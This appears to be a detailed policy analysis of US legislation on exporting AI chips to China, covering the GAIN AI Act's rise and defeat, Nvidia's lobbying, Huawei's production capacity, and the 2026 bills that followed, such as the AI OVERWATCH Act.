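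Nvidia had answered that Chinese orders could lead to more production. That is plausible over several years but not several months. A new TSMC plant takes two to four years to build, and TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because they had expanded after the pandemic to meet orders that turned out to be inflated. When Nvidia asked TSMC for more capacity, TSMC reportedly refused. More Chinese demand in 2026 could have changed who got the chips, but it could hardly have increased the number made that year.

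### When does a chip for China displace an American one?

Selling a finished chip takes up no factory capacity, whoever buys it. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in one quarter, and more if it received more orders, according to Capital Brief. If those chips were already in stock, selling them to China would have deprived only Americans who wanted H20s, and probably few did.

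For newly made H20s, the answer depends on whether Nvidia's suppliers had spare capacity. Nvidia claimed that H20 sales had "no impact" on its other products. Amkor packaged the chip and Samsung supplied its memory, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia responds to reports that its H20 GPU for China is ending*, so an H20 didn't have to use TSMC's packaging lines. That supports Nvidia's claim. But TSMC still made the processor, and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that Nvidia could have used the same factories to make more Blackwells. Nvidia's claim can be true only if TSMC had spare wafer capacity of the right kind.

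The best evidence that making chips for China displaces other chips comes from March 2026. When regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed firm orders. CNAS quotes a person familiar with the decision, who attributed it to "a shortage of supply for its advanced stuff". At least some of the capacity set aside for China could therefore serve American buyers.

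The exchange is not one for one. An H200 has a single processor die, while a B200 has two of about the same size, made on a similar TSMC process. Suppose Nvidia has the wafers and memory for 100,000 H200s and uses them for B200s instead:

- **Processors:** 100,000 dies are enough for 50,000 B200s.
- **Memory:** An H200 carries 141 gigabytes and a B200 about 192, so the memory is enough for about 73,000 B200s.
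- **Computing power:** 100,000 H200s have a combined TPP of 1.58 billion (100,000 × 15,800), and 50,000 B200s have 1.8 billion (50,000 × 36,000).

American buyers would get half as many chips but about 14 percent more computing power, and about a third of the memory would be left over. Switching to Vera Rubin is less straightforward because TSMC makes it on the newer 3-nanometer process.

### Who would have received the chips?

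Since Nvidia could have chosen among American buyers, the largest cloud and AI companies were best placed to benefit. They already had contracts with Nvidia and the money to place large orders. Universities had less to gain because their main problem is cost.

Renting eight H100s for 30 days would have cost a laboratory about $18,900 at the September 2026 price, up from $15,500 a month earlier. A right to buy chips doesn't help a laboratory that can't afford them. CNAS recommends more money for the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing time. Congress approved $30 million in fiscal 2026 funding for the program, enough to rent about 1,000 H100s for a year at the September price.

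Universities might still have benefited if the act had sent more chips to cloud companies and so lowered rental prices, but the extra supply would have been small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

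Exports to China on the scale allowed by the January 2026 rule on the H200 could have left American buyers noticeably worse off. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule might permit exports of up to one million chips, while AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put the limit at up to two million. Nvidia will make roughly six million AI chips in 2026, according to Somala and Bye's Epoch AI analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026).

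### A shortage might not have triggered the backlog rule

The October and November versions of the GAIN AI Act measured a backlog against commercially standard lead times, which get longer in a general shortage. If every customer waits nine months, a seller can argue that nine months is standard and that an order placed six months ago isn't late. The test would work best when one customer waited much longer than others.

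In 2026 Nvidia might have had more trouble certifying that exports would not reduce production capacity for Americans. The January rule on the H200 already requires exporters to certify something similar, and CNAS doubts that any company could do so credibly when all AI chips depend on the same scarce inputs. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in sales under that rule. A certification restricts exports only if BIS is willing to question it, so the effect of the GAIN AI Act's tighter definitions would also have depended on BIS's willingness to enforce them.

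### How Huawei might gain

The worse the shortage, the more chip sales to China a strictly enforced priority rule would have blocked. Huawei and American buyers would therefore both have had the most to gain from the act when the shortage was worst.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agrees with Jensen Huang that such restrictions backfire. It argued in a 2025 paper that they give Chinese companies a stronger incentive to develop their own chips.

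CNAS (2025) replied that selling chips doesn't create lasting dependence. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, but a chip keeps working after it is sold, and its owner can gradually switch to Chinese software and hardware. CNAS pointed out that American laboratories, including Anthropic, had reduced their reliance on Nvidia. It expected exports to speed up Chinese AI while Beijing continued to build its own chip industry.

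Selling American chips to Alibaba can help Alibaba build better models and also take a customer from Huawei. How much Huawei loses depends on whether it had chips to offer instead.

### Can Huawei fill the orders?

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total, according to Somala and Bye. Its flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Counting both the number of chips and their performance, they estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

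The chips in one of China's largest AI data centers are consistent with that gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, which let them estimate that four buildings hold about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

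Three of the four buildings at Horinger were operating, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The range is wide because satellite images don't show which chips are in a building, but even the upper end is far below Colossus 2's capacity.

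*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. If each has half the performance of an H100, the site would have roughly the same capacity as Horinger.

| Source of computing power | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
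| DeepSeek's reported Ascend plan | 80,000 |
| All Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Foreign cloud computing used by China in 2026 | 1 million |

DeepSeek's plan somewhat supports ITIF's argument, because a leading laboratory that uses Ascends will help Huawei improve them. But DeepSeek also reportedly trained on smuggled Blackwells, so it probably turned to Huawei partly because it couldn't get enough Nvidia chips.

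Huawei's biggest problem is production. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't fit transistors as densely as TSMC because American rules keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers, out of China. Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce such machines until after 2030. Another order from Alibaba would give Huawei more money but wouldn't let SMIC make denser chips next year. The GAIN AI Act would not have changed the rules on those machines, so Huawei's current weakness is evidence for equipment controls more than for giving American buyers priority.

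Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, systems that connect 8,192 of them, and later processors stacked in layers. Somala and Bye still expect it to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Their forecast doesn't quite settle whether restrictions make Huawei improve faster than it otherwise would, as Jensen Huang argues. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia, but testing Huang's claim would require knowing how Huawei would have done if Nvidia had been free to sell everything in China, which nobody can observe.

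### Beijing keeps the chips out

Huang's argument for selling to China was partly tested in 2026. Washington opened the market to the H200 in January and eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Deliveries were still negligible in July, as *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported, and by then Beijing was the main obstacle.

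China let the first H200s in around August, under its own case-by-case import licences. Each buyer's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). The $2.4 billion followed, and on November 17 Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

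Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong even though the companies' need for computing power was growing. If Beijing limits purchases whenever it likes, American sales can't keep China dependent on Nvidia the way Huang hopes.

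Washington's frequent rule changes may have taught Beijing this lesson, as Nvidia's defenders can argue, but China's push for its own chips is older than the American controls. ITIF's paper itself quotes an estimate that, almost every year since 2014, China has probably spent as much as the US CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking.

China's refusal has not left Nvidia short of money for research either. Its data center revenue more than doubled in a year, and only about 2 percent of the latest quarter's came from licensed sales to China. This weakens the argument that restricting sales would hurt research funding, although a company in a less favorable market might suffer more from losing its Chinese sales.

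### Would fewer American chips slow Chinese AI?

A shortage of chips limits research as well as the training of new models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research. More chips allow more experiments and better products, and those products bring in revenue for further research. Carnegie therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

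Brookings blames Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power on both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's products, Chinese companies would probably have bought much less than their American rivals.

Chinese laboratories can also rent computing power abroad. China will use the equivalent of about one million H100s in foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures that the Russian site ServerNews relayed in October. The Commerce Department's new limits on remote access may reduce the 2027 figure. The GAIN AI Act covered chip sales but not rentals from foreign companies, so a Chinese laboratory could have rented computing power to make up for some of the chips it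 lost.

### If the GAIN AI Act had been law in 2026

American buyers would have had first claim on the H200s now in Hong Kong, and some would surely have wanted them, since an H200 rented for $4.56 an hour in September. Nvidia might also have made fewer H200s. The wafers for 600,000 of them could have produced about 300,000 B200s, equal to 5 percent of the chips Nvidia will make in 2026.

The 600,000 figure may be too high. At about $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales of licensed Hopper products to China. Some could be stock that Nvidia or its partners have yet to sell. But if the number is roughly right, American buyers could have gained a modest amount of computing power without much immediate harm to Chinese AI, since Beijing was keeping the chips out of the mainland anyway. Huawei wouldn't have gained much, because Beijing was already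 protecting it from most of this competition.

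## The 2025 defense bill: how the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate and was dropped

The GAIN AI Act came closest to becoming law in autumn 2025, as a short title in the Senate's version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Senators added it without committee review and negotiators removed it in private, so few members of Congress had to take a public position on it.

### How it got into the Senate bill

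Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) dates Banks's first version to August. On September 2 he and Warren submitted the text as an amendment to the defense bill, numbered 3714 in the Congressional Record (2025). The Senate never votes on most of the amendments its members submit, but on September 4 Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the text into a much larger amendment of his own.

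Wicker's amendment contained other foreign policy measures. One would let the president sanction Chinese state-owned institutions that finance opioid trafficking, and another would penalize countries that wrongfully detain Americans. The Foreign Relations Committee had already approved both, but no committee had approved the GAIN AI Act. Neuffer complained about this in a letter the next day and sent copies to the leaders of seven committees, including the two with the best claim to review the text, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs.

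Wicker and the senior Democrat on his committee, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, offered their package as a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text of a bill. This helped the GAIN AI Act because its supporters no longer had to win a vote to add it, while opponents had to persuade Wicker to drop it or find floor time to strike it. Floor time was scarce by late September, when the bill had stalled and senators were discussing a deal that would allow only 17 further amendments, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

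Cotton, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, endorsed the GAIN AI Act on September 11. Mintz calls him the first Republican to back it publicly. His endorsement made it harder for the White House to treat the measure as one senator's project when Sacks asked Senate Republicans later that month to remove it from the defense bill. Sacks was already on poor terms with Warren, one of the bill's main sponsors. On September 17 she and seven other members of Congress had questioned whether he was working more than the 130 days a year that the law allows a temporary government employee.

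Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, failed to get the GAIN AI Act removed in the Senate. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that the substitute was still pending on the morning of October 9. Later that day, the Senate passed the defense bill by 77 votes to 20 with the act included. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* describes the manager's package that carried the act as a set of noncontroversial amendments, despite Sacks's opposition.

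The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defense bill, so the 77 votes for that bill are poor evidence of how many senators wanted the act. The bill covered everything from weapons to military construction, and a senator who disliked the GAIN AI Act had little reason to vote against all of that, particularly when the House could still remove it.

### The House passed nothing to match

The House sponsors had tried to add the same policy to their chamber's defense bill through Amendment 900, which Neuffer's letter mentions. The House passed the bill without the amendment on September 10, by 231 votes to 196.

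The House bill omitted the GAIN AI Act and, as Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) notes, also left out the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with foreign users who reach American chips over the internet. The AI amendments it did include were much less contentious. One would require the Defense Department to report every year on its use of AI to modernize its business practices.

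The Chip Security Act played little part in this fight. It was not in the House bill, and Export Compliance Daily does not mention it in its account of the export control measures that Wicker added in September. It is unclear whether any member formally offered it as an amendment. Nvidia listed it among the subjects of its lobbying that autumn, but the reports of the final negotiations are about the GAIN AI Act. The Chip Security Act remained a standalone bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up in March 2026.

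After the Senate vote, Banks tried to improve the GAIN AI Act's chances with the revisions he announced on October 23. Standalone bills followed in the House on October 31 and in the Senate on November 6. They gave negotiators a narrower text and the sponsors a fallback if the defense bill left the measure out.

Even after the new bills were introduced, the GAIN AI Act was only in the Senate's defense bill when negotiations with the House began. Introducing a bill in the House showed that some members supported the policy, but not that the chamber had accepted it, as including it in the House's defense bill would have.

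### The White House joins in

Until November, opposition inside the administration had come mainly from Sacks. On November 19, Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) reported that he now had the backing of the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's dealings with Congress. Officials were calling important lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and telling them to oppose the GAIN AI Act. Axios put the measure's chances of getting into the final bill at "slim to none".

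The Axios report relied on four unnamed people, and the White House didn't respond to its request for comment. But Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described the same effort the next morning, also citing people familiar with it. Together, the two reports are good evidence that the effort took place.

The campaign dismayed people who had expected Trump to be tough on China. Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, wrote that if the reports were accurate, it was one of the "more baffling policy reversals" of Trump's second term.

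Negotiators missed their goal of finishing before Thanksgiving. In early December, two people familiar with the talks said the final bill would probably leave out the GAIN AI Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). On December 3, Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had kept it out, although its source cautioned that this could still change.

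Jensen Huang met Trump in Washington that day to discuss export controls and called the omission wise, according to Particle.news' *Congress Leaves GAIN AI Out of Defense Bill*. He also spoke to reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office. His visit probably came too late to change the result. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) appeared at 12:50 p.m. Washington time, and the White House had been calling lawmakers for at least two weeks.

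The Armed Services Committees released the final 3,086-page text without the GAIN AI Act. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) dates the release to late on Sunday, December 7, while the Congressional Research Service gives December 8. The House approved the bill on December 10 and the Senate on December 17, and Trump signed it on December 18.

### Why did it fall?

The lack of a matching House provision certainly hurt the GAIN AI Act's chances, because negotiators needed a reason to keep something only one chamber had passed. But this can't be the whole explanation, since restrictions on American investment in China started from the same position and survived.

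Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had written the FIGHT China Act (Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart China). It would have stopped American money from going into Chinese AI, quantum computing and other technologies with military uses. Like the GAIN AI Act, it was in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's. One of Nextgov/FCW's sources conceded that the GAIN AI Act might be dead but thought supporters could still save the investment limits.

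The final law did restrict investment, through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act sets rules for American investment in sensitive technologies linked to China and other countries of concern (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). It authorizes $150 million a year for two years to run the program, about nine times the annual amount the Treasury Department requested in early 2024 to set up such a program.

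The investment limits had two advantages that may explain the difference. First, they gave the executive firmer legal authority for a program it already ran. President Biden had ordered such restrictions in 2023, and the Treasury's rules were still in force under Trump. The GAIN AI Act would have created a new system and forced BIS to refuse licences in some cases. Second, White House officials were telling lawmakers to oppose the GAIN AI Act, while neither Nextgov/FCW nor Kraus describes any such campaign against the investment limits.

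Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and a group of technology companies had tried to use the defense bill to stop states from regulating AI, but that measure failed too. On December 2 Scalise said that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). House leaders therefore did not do everything Sacks wanted. They may have wanted to keep contested AI policy out of the defense bill altogether, in which case the GAIN AI Act could have failed even if the White House had stayed neutral.

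However, Scalise's remark was about state laws, not chips, and Axios does not report how he responded to the calls about the GAIN AI Act. Johnson's view is also unclear. Huang's appearance outside the speaker's office shows that Nvidia's chief executive could get close to Johnson, but not what Johnson told the negotiators.

The committee leaders were probably divided. Mintz lists Wicker and Reed as backers of the GAIN AI Act, though perhaps only because their package contained it. They were two of the four Armed Services leaders responsible for the final text, so the pressure to drop the act probably came from the House or from outside those committees. Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, was a lead sponsor, but the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, did not signal support for chip measures until December 2026. Brian Mast, who chairs House Foreign Affairs, soon introduced a stricter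 chip bill, so he probably did not oppose the act's aim. He could have objected to the Senate writing export law without his committee, but there is no evidence that he did.

White House opposition is therefore the best explanation for why negotiators dropped this measure and kept the investment limits. The lack of a House provision made the measure easier to drop. Nobody has publicly established who made the final decision. Reports show that White House officials asked lawmakers to oppose the bill, but not that this request decided the outcome.

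It is also unclear how far the White House was acting for Nvidia. According to Axios, Huang had convinced important officials that the country benefits when an American company serves the Chinese market. But Sacks already favored selling American chips widely, and Huang didn't always succeed. He had asked Trump to raise AI chip sales with Xi Jinping, but officials rejected the idea after a fight inside the administration.

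### Did Nvidia spend $5 million against the bill?

Banks blamed Nvidia's lobbying spending for the GAIN AI Act being dropped, and he repeated the charge a year later at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, 2026. He told Huang that "Nvidia spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists in this town" to fight his bill, as quoted in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

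The sum is almost exactly what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, puts that spending at $4.95 million, nearly eight times the $640,000 Nvidia spent in 2024. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which uses Bloomberg's count, puts it at $4.9 million.

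Some of that money can't have gone toward fighting the GAIN AI Act, because Nvidia spent it before Banks introduced the bill. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, reports that Nvidia had spent $3.46 million by the end of September, including $1.9 million in the third quarter, which leaves $1.56 million for the first half of the year. Nvidia first reported $1.44 million for the fourth quarter, and Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company, later listed $1.46 million.

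| Period in 2025 | Nvidia's reported lobbying | What was happening to the GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | $1.56 million | Banks had not yet introduced it |
| July to September | $1.9 million | Wicker added it to the Senate package |
| October to December | $1.46 million | The Senate passed it and negotiators dropped it |

Nvidia therefore spent at most about $3.4 million lobbying against the bill, according to these disclosures. It almost certainly spent less, because a company reports one quarterly total for all its lobbying. The fourth-quarter disclosure reproduced by Quiver Quantitative covers the Chip Security Act, the defense bill, export regulations, energy, quantum computing, competition policy and workforce development, but does not mention the GAIN AI Act by name.

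A later filing has the same problem. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026 but didn't divide it among the five policy areas listed, so outsiders can't calculate what it spent on any single bill. Banks had made a more defensible claim in late 2025, when he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Nvidia was spending "literally millions of dollars" against his legislation. That could be true, but the filings aren't detailed enough to confirm it either.

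"Dozens of lobbyists" also goes beyond what three of the main filings show. The Vogel Group (2025), a lobbying firm that Nvidia hired in early August, reported $40,000 for the third quarter and listed five lobbyists. BGR Government Affairs (2026), which Nvidia hired about a week later, reported $120,000 for the fourth quarter and also listed five. Nvidia's own filing for early 2026 lists five more. The three filings list 15 people in total, though Nvidia may have employed other firms.

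The lobbyists' connections may have mattered more than their number. BGR's team included a former deputy chief of staff and a former legislative director to Wicker. Two members, one of them a former Wicker aide, had worked on congressional relations for a president. Another member had been chief of staff to Representative LaHood, an original cosponsor of the Chip Security Act.

There is no sign that the Wicker connection helped Nvidia. Nvidia hired BGR in mid-August, Wicker put the GAIN AI Act into his package three weeks later, and the act stayed there through the Senate vote. BGR reported lobbying only the House and Senate, so its filing doesn't link the firm to the White House's campaign either. The filing describes the work in general terms, as advice and advocacy on the semiconductor trade and AI.

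The GAIN AI Act was dropped even though companies that supported it spent more on lobbying than Nvidia, which opposed it. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the supporters, together spent about $28 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than five times as much as Nvidia. Anthropic had its first $1 million lobbying quarter that summer and listed the bill among its subjects, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). These totals cover many other issues, and Amazon and Microsoft may have cared much less about this bill than Nvidia did. Even so, the totals make it unlikely that Nvidia won simply by outspending the bill's supporters.

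Huang probably helped Nvidia more than its lobbyists did. He met Trump several times during the year, and a president's officials can pressure congressional leaders in ways that a hired lobbyist cannot. Lobbying disclosures don't measure that kind of access, so they may understate Nvidia's influence on the result even though they overstate what it spent on this one bill.

### After the defeat

While negotiators were finishing the defense bill, the White House was deciding whether to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. This had made the fight over the GAIN AI Act more urgent, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story.

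Trump chose to allow H200 sales in December 2025, and the Commerce Department issued its rule in January 2026. The rule included a condition about adequate supply in the United States, so a weaker form of the sponsors' idea became policy, though the administration could change it on its own.

The new defense law barred the Defense Department from using DeepSeek's models, yet the government was now willing to license the sale of H200s to China, where DeepSeek develops those models. Kraus calls the chip approvals "a notable exception" to the law's general effort to separate American technology from China's.

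China hawks had another bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Act, ready before the defense bill was final. Transport Topics described it as a way to write the existing limits on chip sales into law. Particle.news, relaying a Financial Times report, said it would block sales of H200 and Blackwell chips to China for 30 months. It would therefore have stopped the H200 sales that Trump was about to allow, even if no American buyer wanted the chips. Banks later made a similar shift from giving American buyers priority to prohibiting sales when he took up the AI OVERWATCH Act.

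## The 2026 defense bill: the Chip Security Act and the successor to GAIN AI

Unlike the GAIN AI Act, the three chip bills of 2026 went through a committee before the Senate's managers tried to put them in the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three. By December the bills were close to becoming law, partly because of a scandal at Nvidia.

### From priority to prohibition

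Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act advanced first. His committee approved it 42–2 on January 21, 2026, the same month the Commerce Department opened the Chinese market to the H200. Two Republicans, Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky, voted against it, and a third, Darrell Issa of California, voted "present", according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Mast presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits on the most advanced chips. Roll Call (2026) reported that Mast told David Sacks on X that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that Mast would "advise the opposite".

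The bill sets two thresholds for chip performance. Selling a chip above the lower threshold to a country of concern requires a licence, which Congress can block by passing a joint resolution. Sales to those countries are illegal if the chip is above the higher threshold. This bans sales of Blackwell chips, but Commerce could still license chips such as the H200. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) compares Congress's review of these licences to its existing review of arms sales.

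In January, the proposed ban on Blackwell sales was to last at least two years. By December, negotiators were considering a version that shortened it to 18 months. If Trump signed that version in late December 2026 and the ban began that day, it could expire in June 2028, almost seven months before his term ends. A two-year ban would have expired about a month before the end of his term.

Congress would struggle to block other licences, because a joint resolution goes to the president, who would presumably veto an attempt to stop a sale his own administration had approved. Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The review would still delay each sale, by up to 30 days according to Faisal, and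 force the administration to defend the sale in public. But only the ban on the most advanced chips would reliably stop a president who wanted to sell.

| | GAIN AI Act, November 2025 Senate bill | AI OVERWATCH Act, as reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips for China | Allowed if Americans have had first claim and BIS approves | Barred for at least 18 months |
| H200-class chips for China | Same as for Blackwell | Allowed if BIS approves and Congress does not block the licence |
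| Who vouches for American supply | The seller | The Commerce Department, in the version FDD Action described in April |
| Chinese use of chips in foreign data centers | Not covered | Covered |

The main idea kept from the GAIN AI Act is that exports should not leave Americans short of chips. In the version FDD Action described, Commerce would certify this instead of the seller. A seller knows its orders but has a reason to describe them favorably. Commerce has less reason to do so, unless the White House wants the sale. Neither Faisal nor Al-Eqtisadiah mentions the certification in describing the December text, so negotiators may have dropped it. They don't mention the right of first refusal either.

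The January rule on the H200 gave lawmakers a reason to prefer a ban. That rule also relied on certifications, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" its detailed terms. Lawfare reported that Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS concluded the certifications would be hard to verify because a buyer could redirect the chips once they were in China. A flat ban is much easier to enforce against an honest seller, because BIS doesn't have to judge anyone's backlog or trust a customer's promises, but it does nothing more to stop smugglers, who were already breaking the law.

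In the Senate, Warren announced on February 10 that she and Banks would introduce a bill to ban sales of certain chips to China and give Congress some power to block others. She had just met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). The new bill had the same two main Senate sponsors as the GAIN AI Act and at least one of the same corporate supporters, Anthropic.

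### Three bills in one amendment

The Chip Security Act passed committee most easily, with a 42–0 vote in March. The committee approved more export control bills on April 22. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that industry was already worried about new limits on chipmaking tools, the subject of the MATCH Act.

The MATCH Act would restrict what companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to Chinese chipmakers, after giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators later replaced its ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement that companies get American permission first.

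In mid-July the Senate's managers decided to include all three bills in their amendment to the defense bill, according to multiple sources cited in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted on Banks's Senate website. The article called this a big win for China hawks but noted that much about the Senate's defense bill was still in flux. The Senate had not passed its bill by mid-October.

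Beijing objected immediately. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the plan to put all three measures in the defense bill as a new escalation in the technological rivalry between the US and China. The objection is understandable, since the three bills would restrict China's access to finished chips, smuggled chips and the machines it needs to make its own.

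The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by a vote of 216–212. The bill would authorize about $1.15 trillion in spending and includes the SAVE America Act, a measure on voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The voting measure may help explain the narrow margin. It also gave negotiators a dispute to settle that was unrelated to chips but could delay the whole bill.

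Huizenga filed the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House bill in June. It probably did not get in, since three right-leaning groups were still asking House leaders in late August to accept the chip measures, which were already in the Senate's version (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). The groups were American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation.

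The conservative groups sensibly addressed their letter to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, because the GAIN AI Act had failed in talks with the House after White House officials called Scalise and others. A letter from conservatives also made it harder to dismiss the bills as a project of Democrats and AI safety donors.

The three chip bills were in a weaker formal position in 2026 than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier. The full Senate had passed that act as part of its defense bill, while the chip bills were in a manager's amendment to a defense bill that the Senate had not yet passed. The chip bills did have political advantages. Committee members had recorded their votes, the wording had changed in response to criticism, and supporters had months to lobby the House leadership.

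### The autumn lobbying

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD spent the autumn trying to get the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Its publisher, Auton AI News, is a small outlet, but the account is consistent with both companies' interests. AMD had applied for licences to sell China its MI325X, a chip roughly comparable to the H200, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a chance to block such sales.

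The lobbying coincided with a visit by Xi Jinping. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats feared Trump would trade away chip controls in the talks, and that Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference about the meeting on September 23. Warren asked Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang would not be at the negotiating table. A statutory ban would prevent Trump from offering Xi Blackwell chips, because selling them would be illegal.

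Nvidia had less immediate revenue at risk than ASML, which expected about 20 percent of its revenue for the year to come from China. Nvidia's interest was in keeping the Chinese market open for later, which is one reason even a temporary ban would matter to it.

### How the Megaspeed affair changed the politics

Congress was mainly concerned about a possible connection between a large Nvidia customer, Chinese intelligence and missing chips.

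Tim Scott wrote to Huang and Lutnick the same day, asking both to testify and threatening subpoenas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*. By November 15, members of both parties were backing tighter legislation, as International Business Times' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026) reported.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, after 11 days away, which worsened the company's position in Congress. The board said that senior government officials had given it input and that his return posed no national security risk. Senator John Cornyn asked, "Based on what?" Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska said that Nvidia should have moved on without Huang. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return* reported that several lawmakers thought the decision made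 tighter controls more urgent. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption" of feeling against Nvidia.

The administration's help became another grievance. At his Senate hearing, Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Huang's access to Trump had probably helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but a year later it gave senators a reason to doubt whether the administration would police the company.

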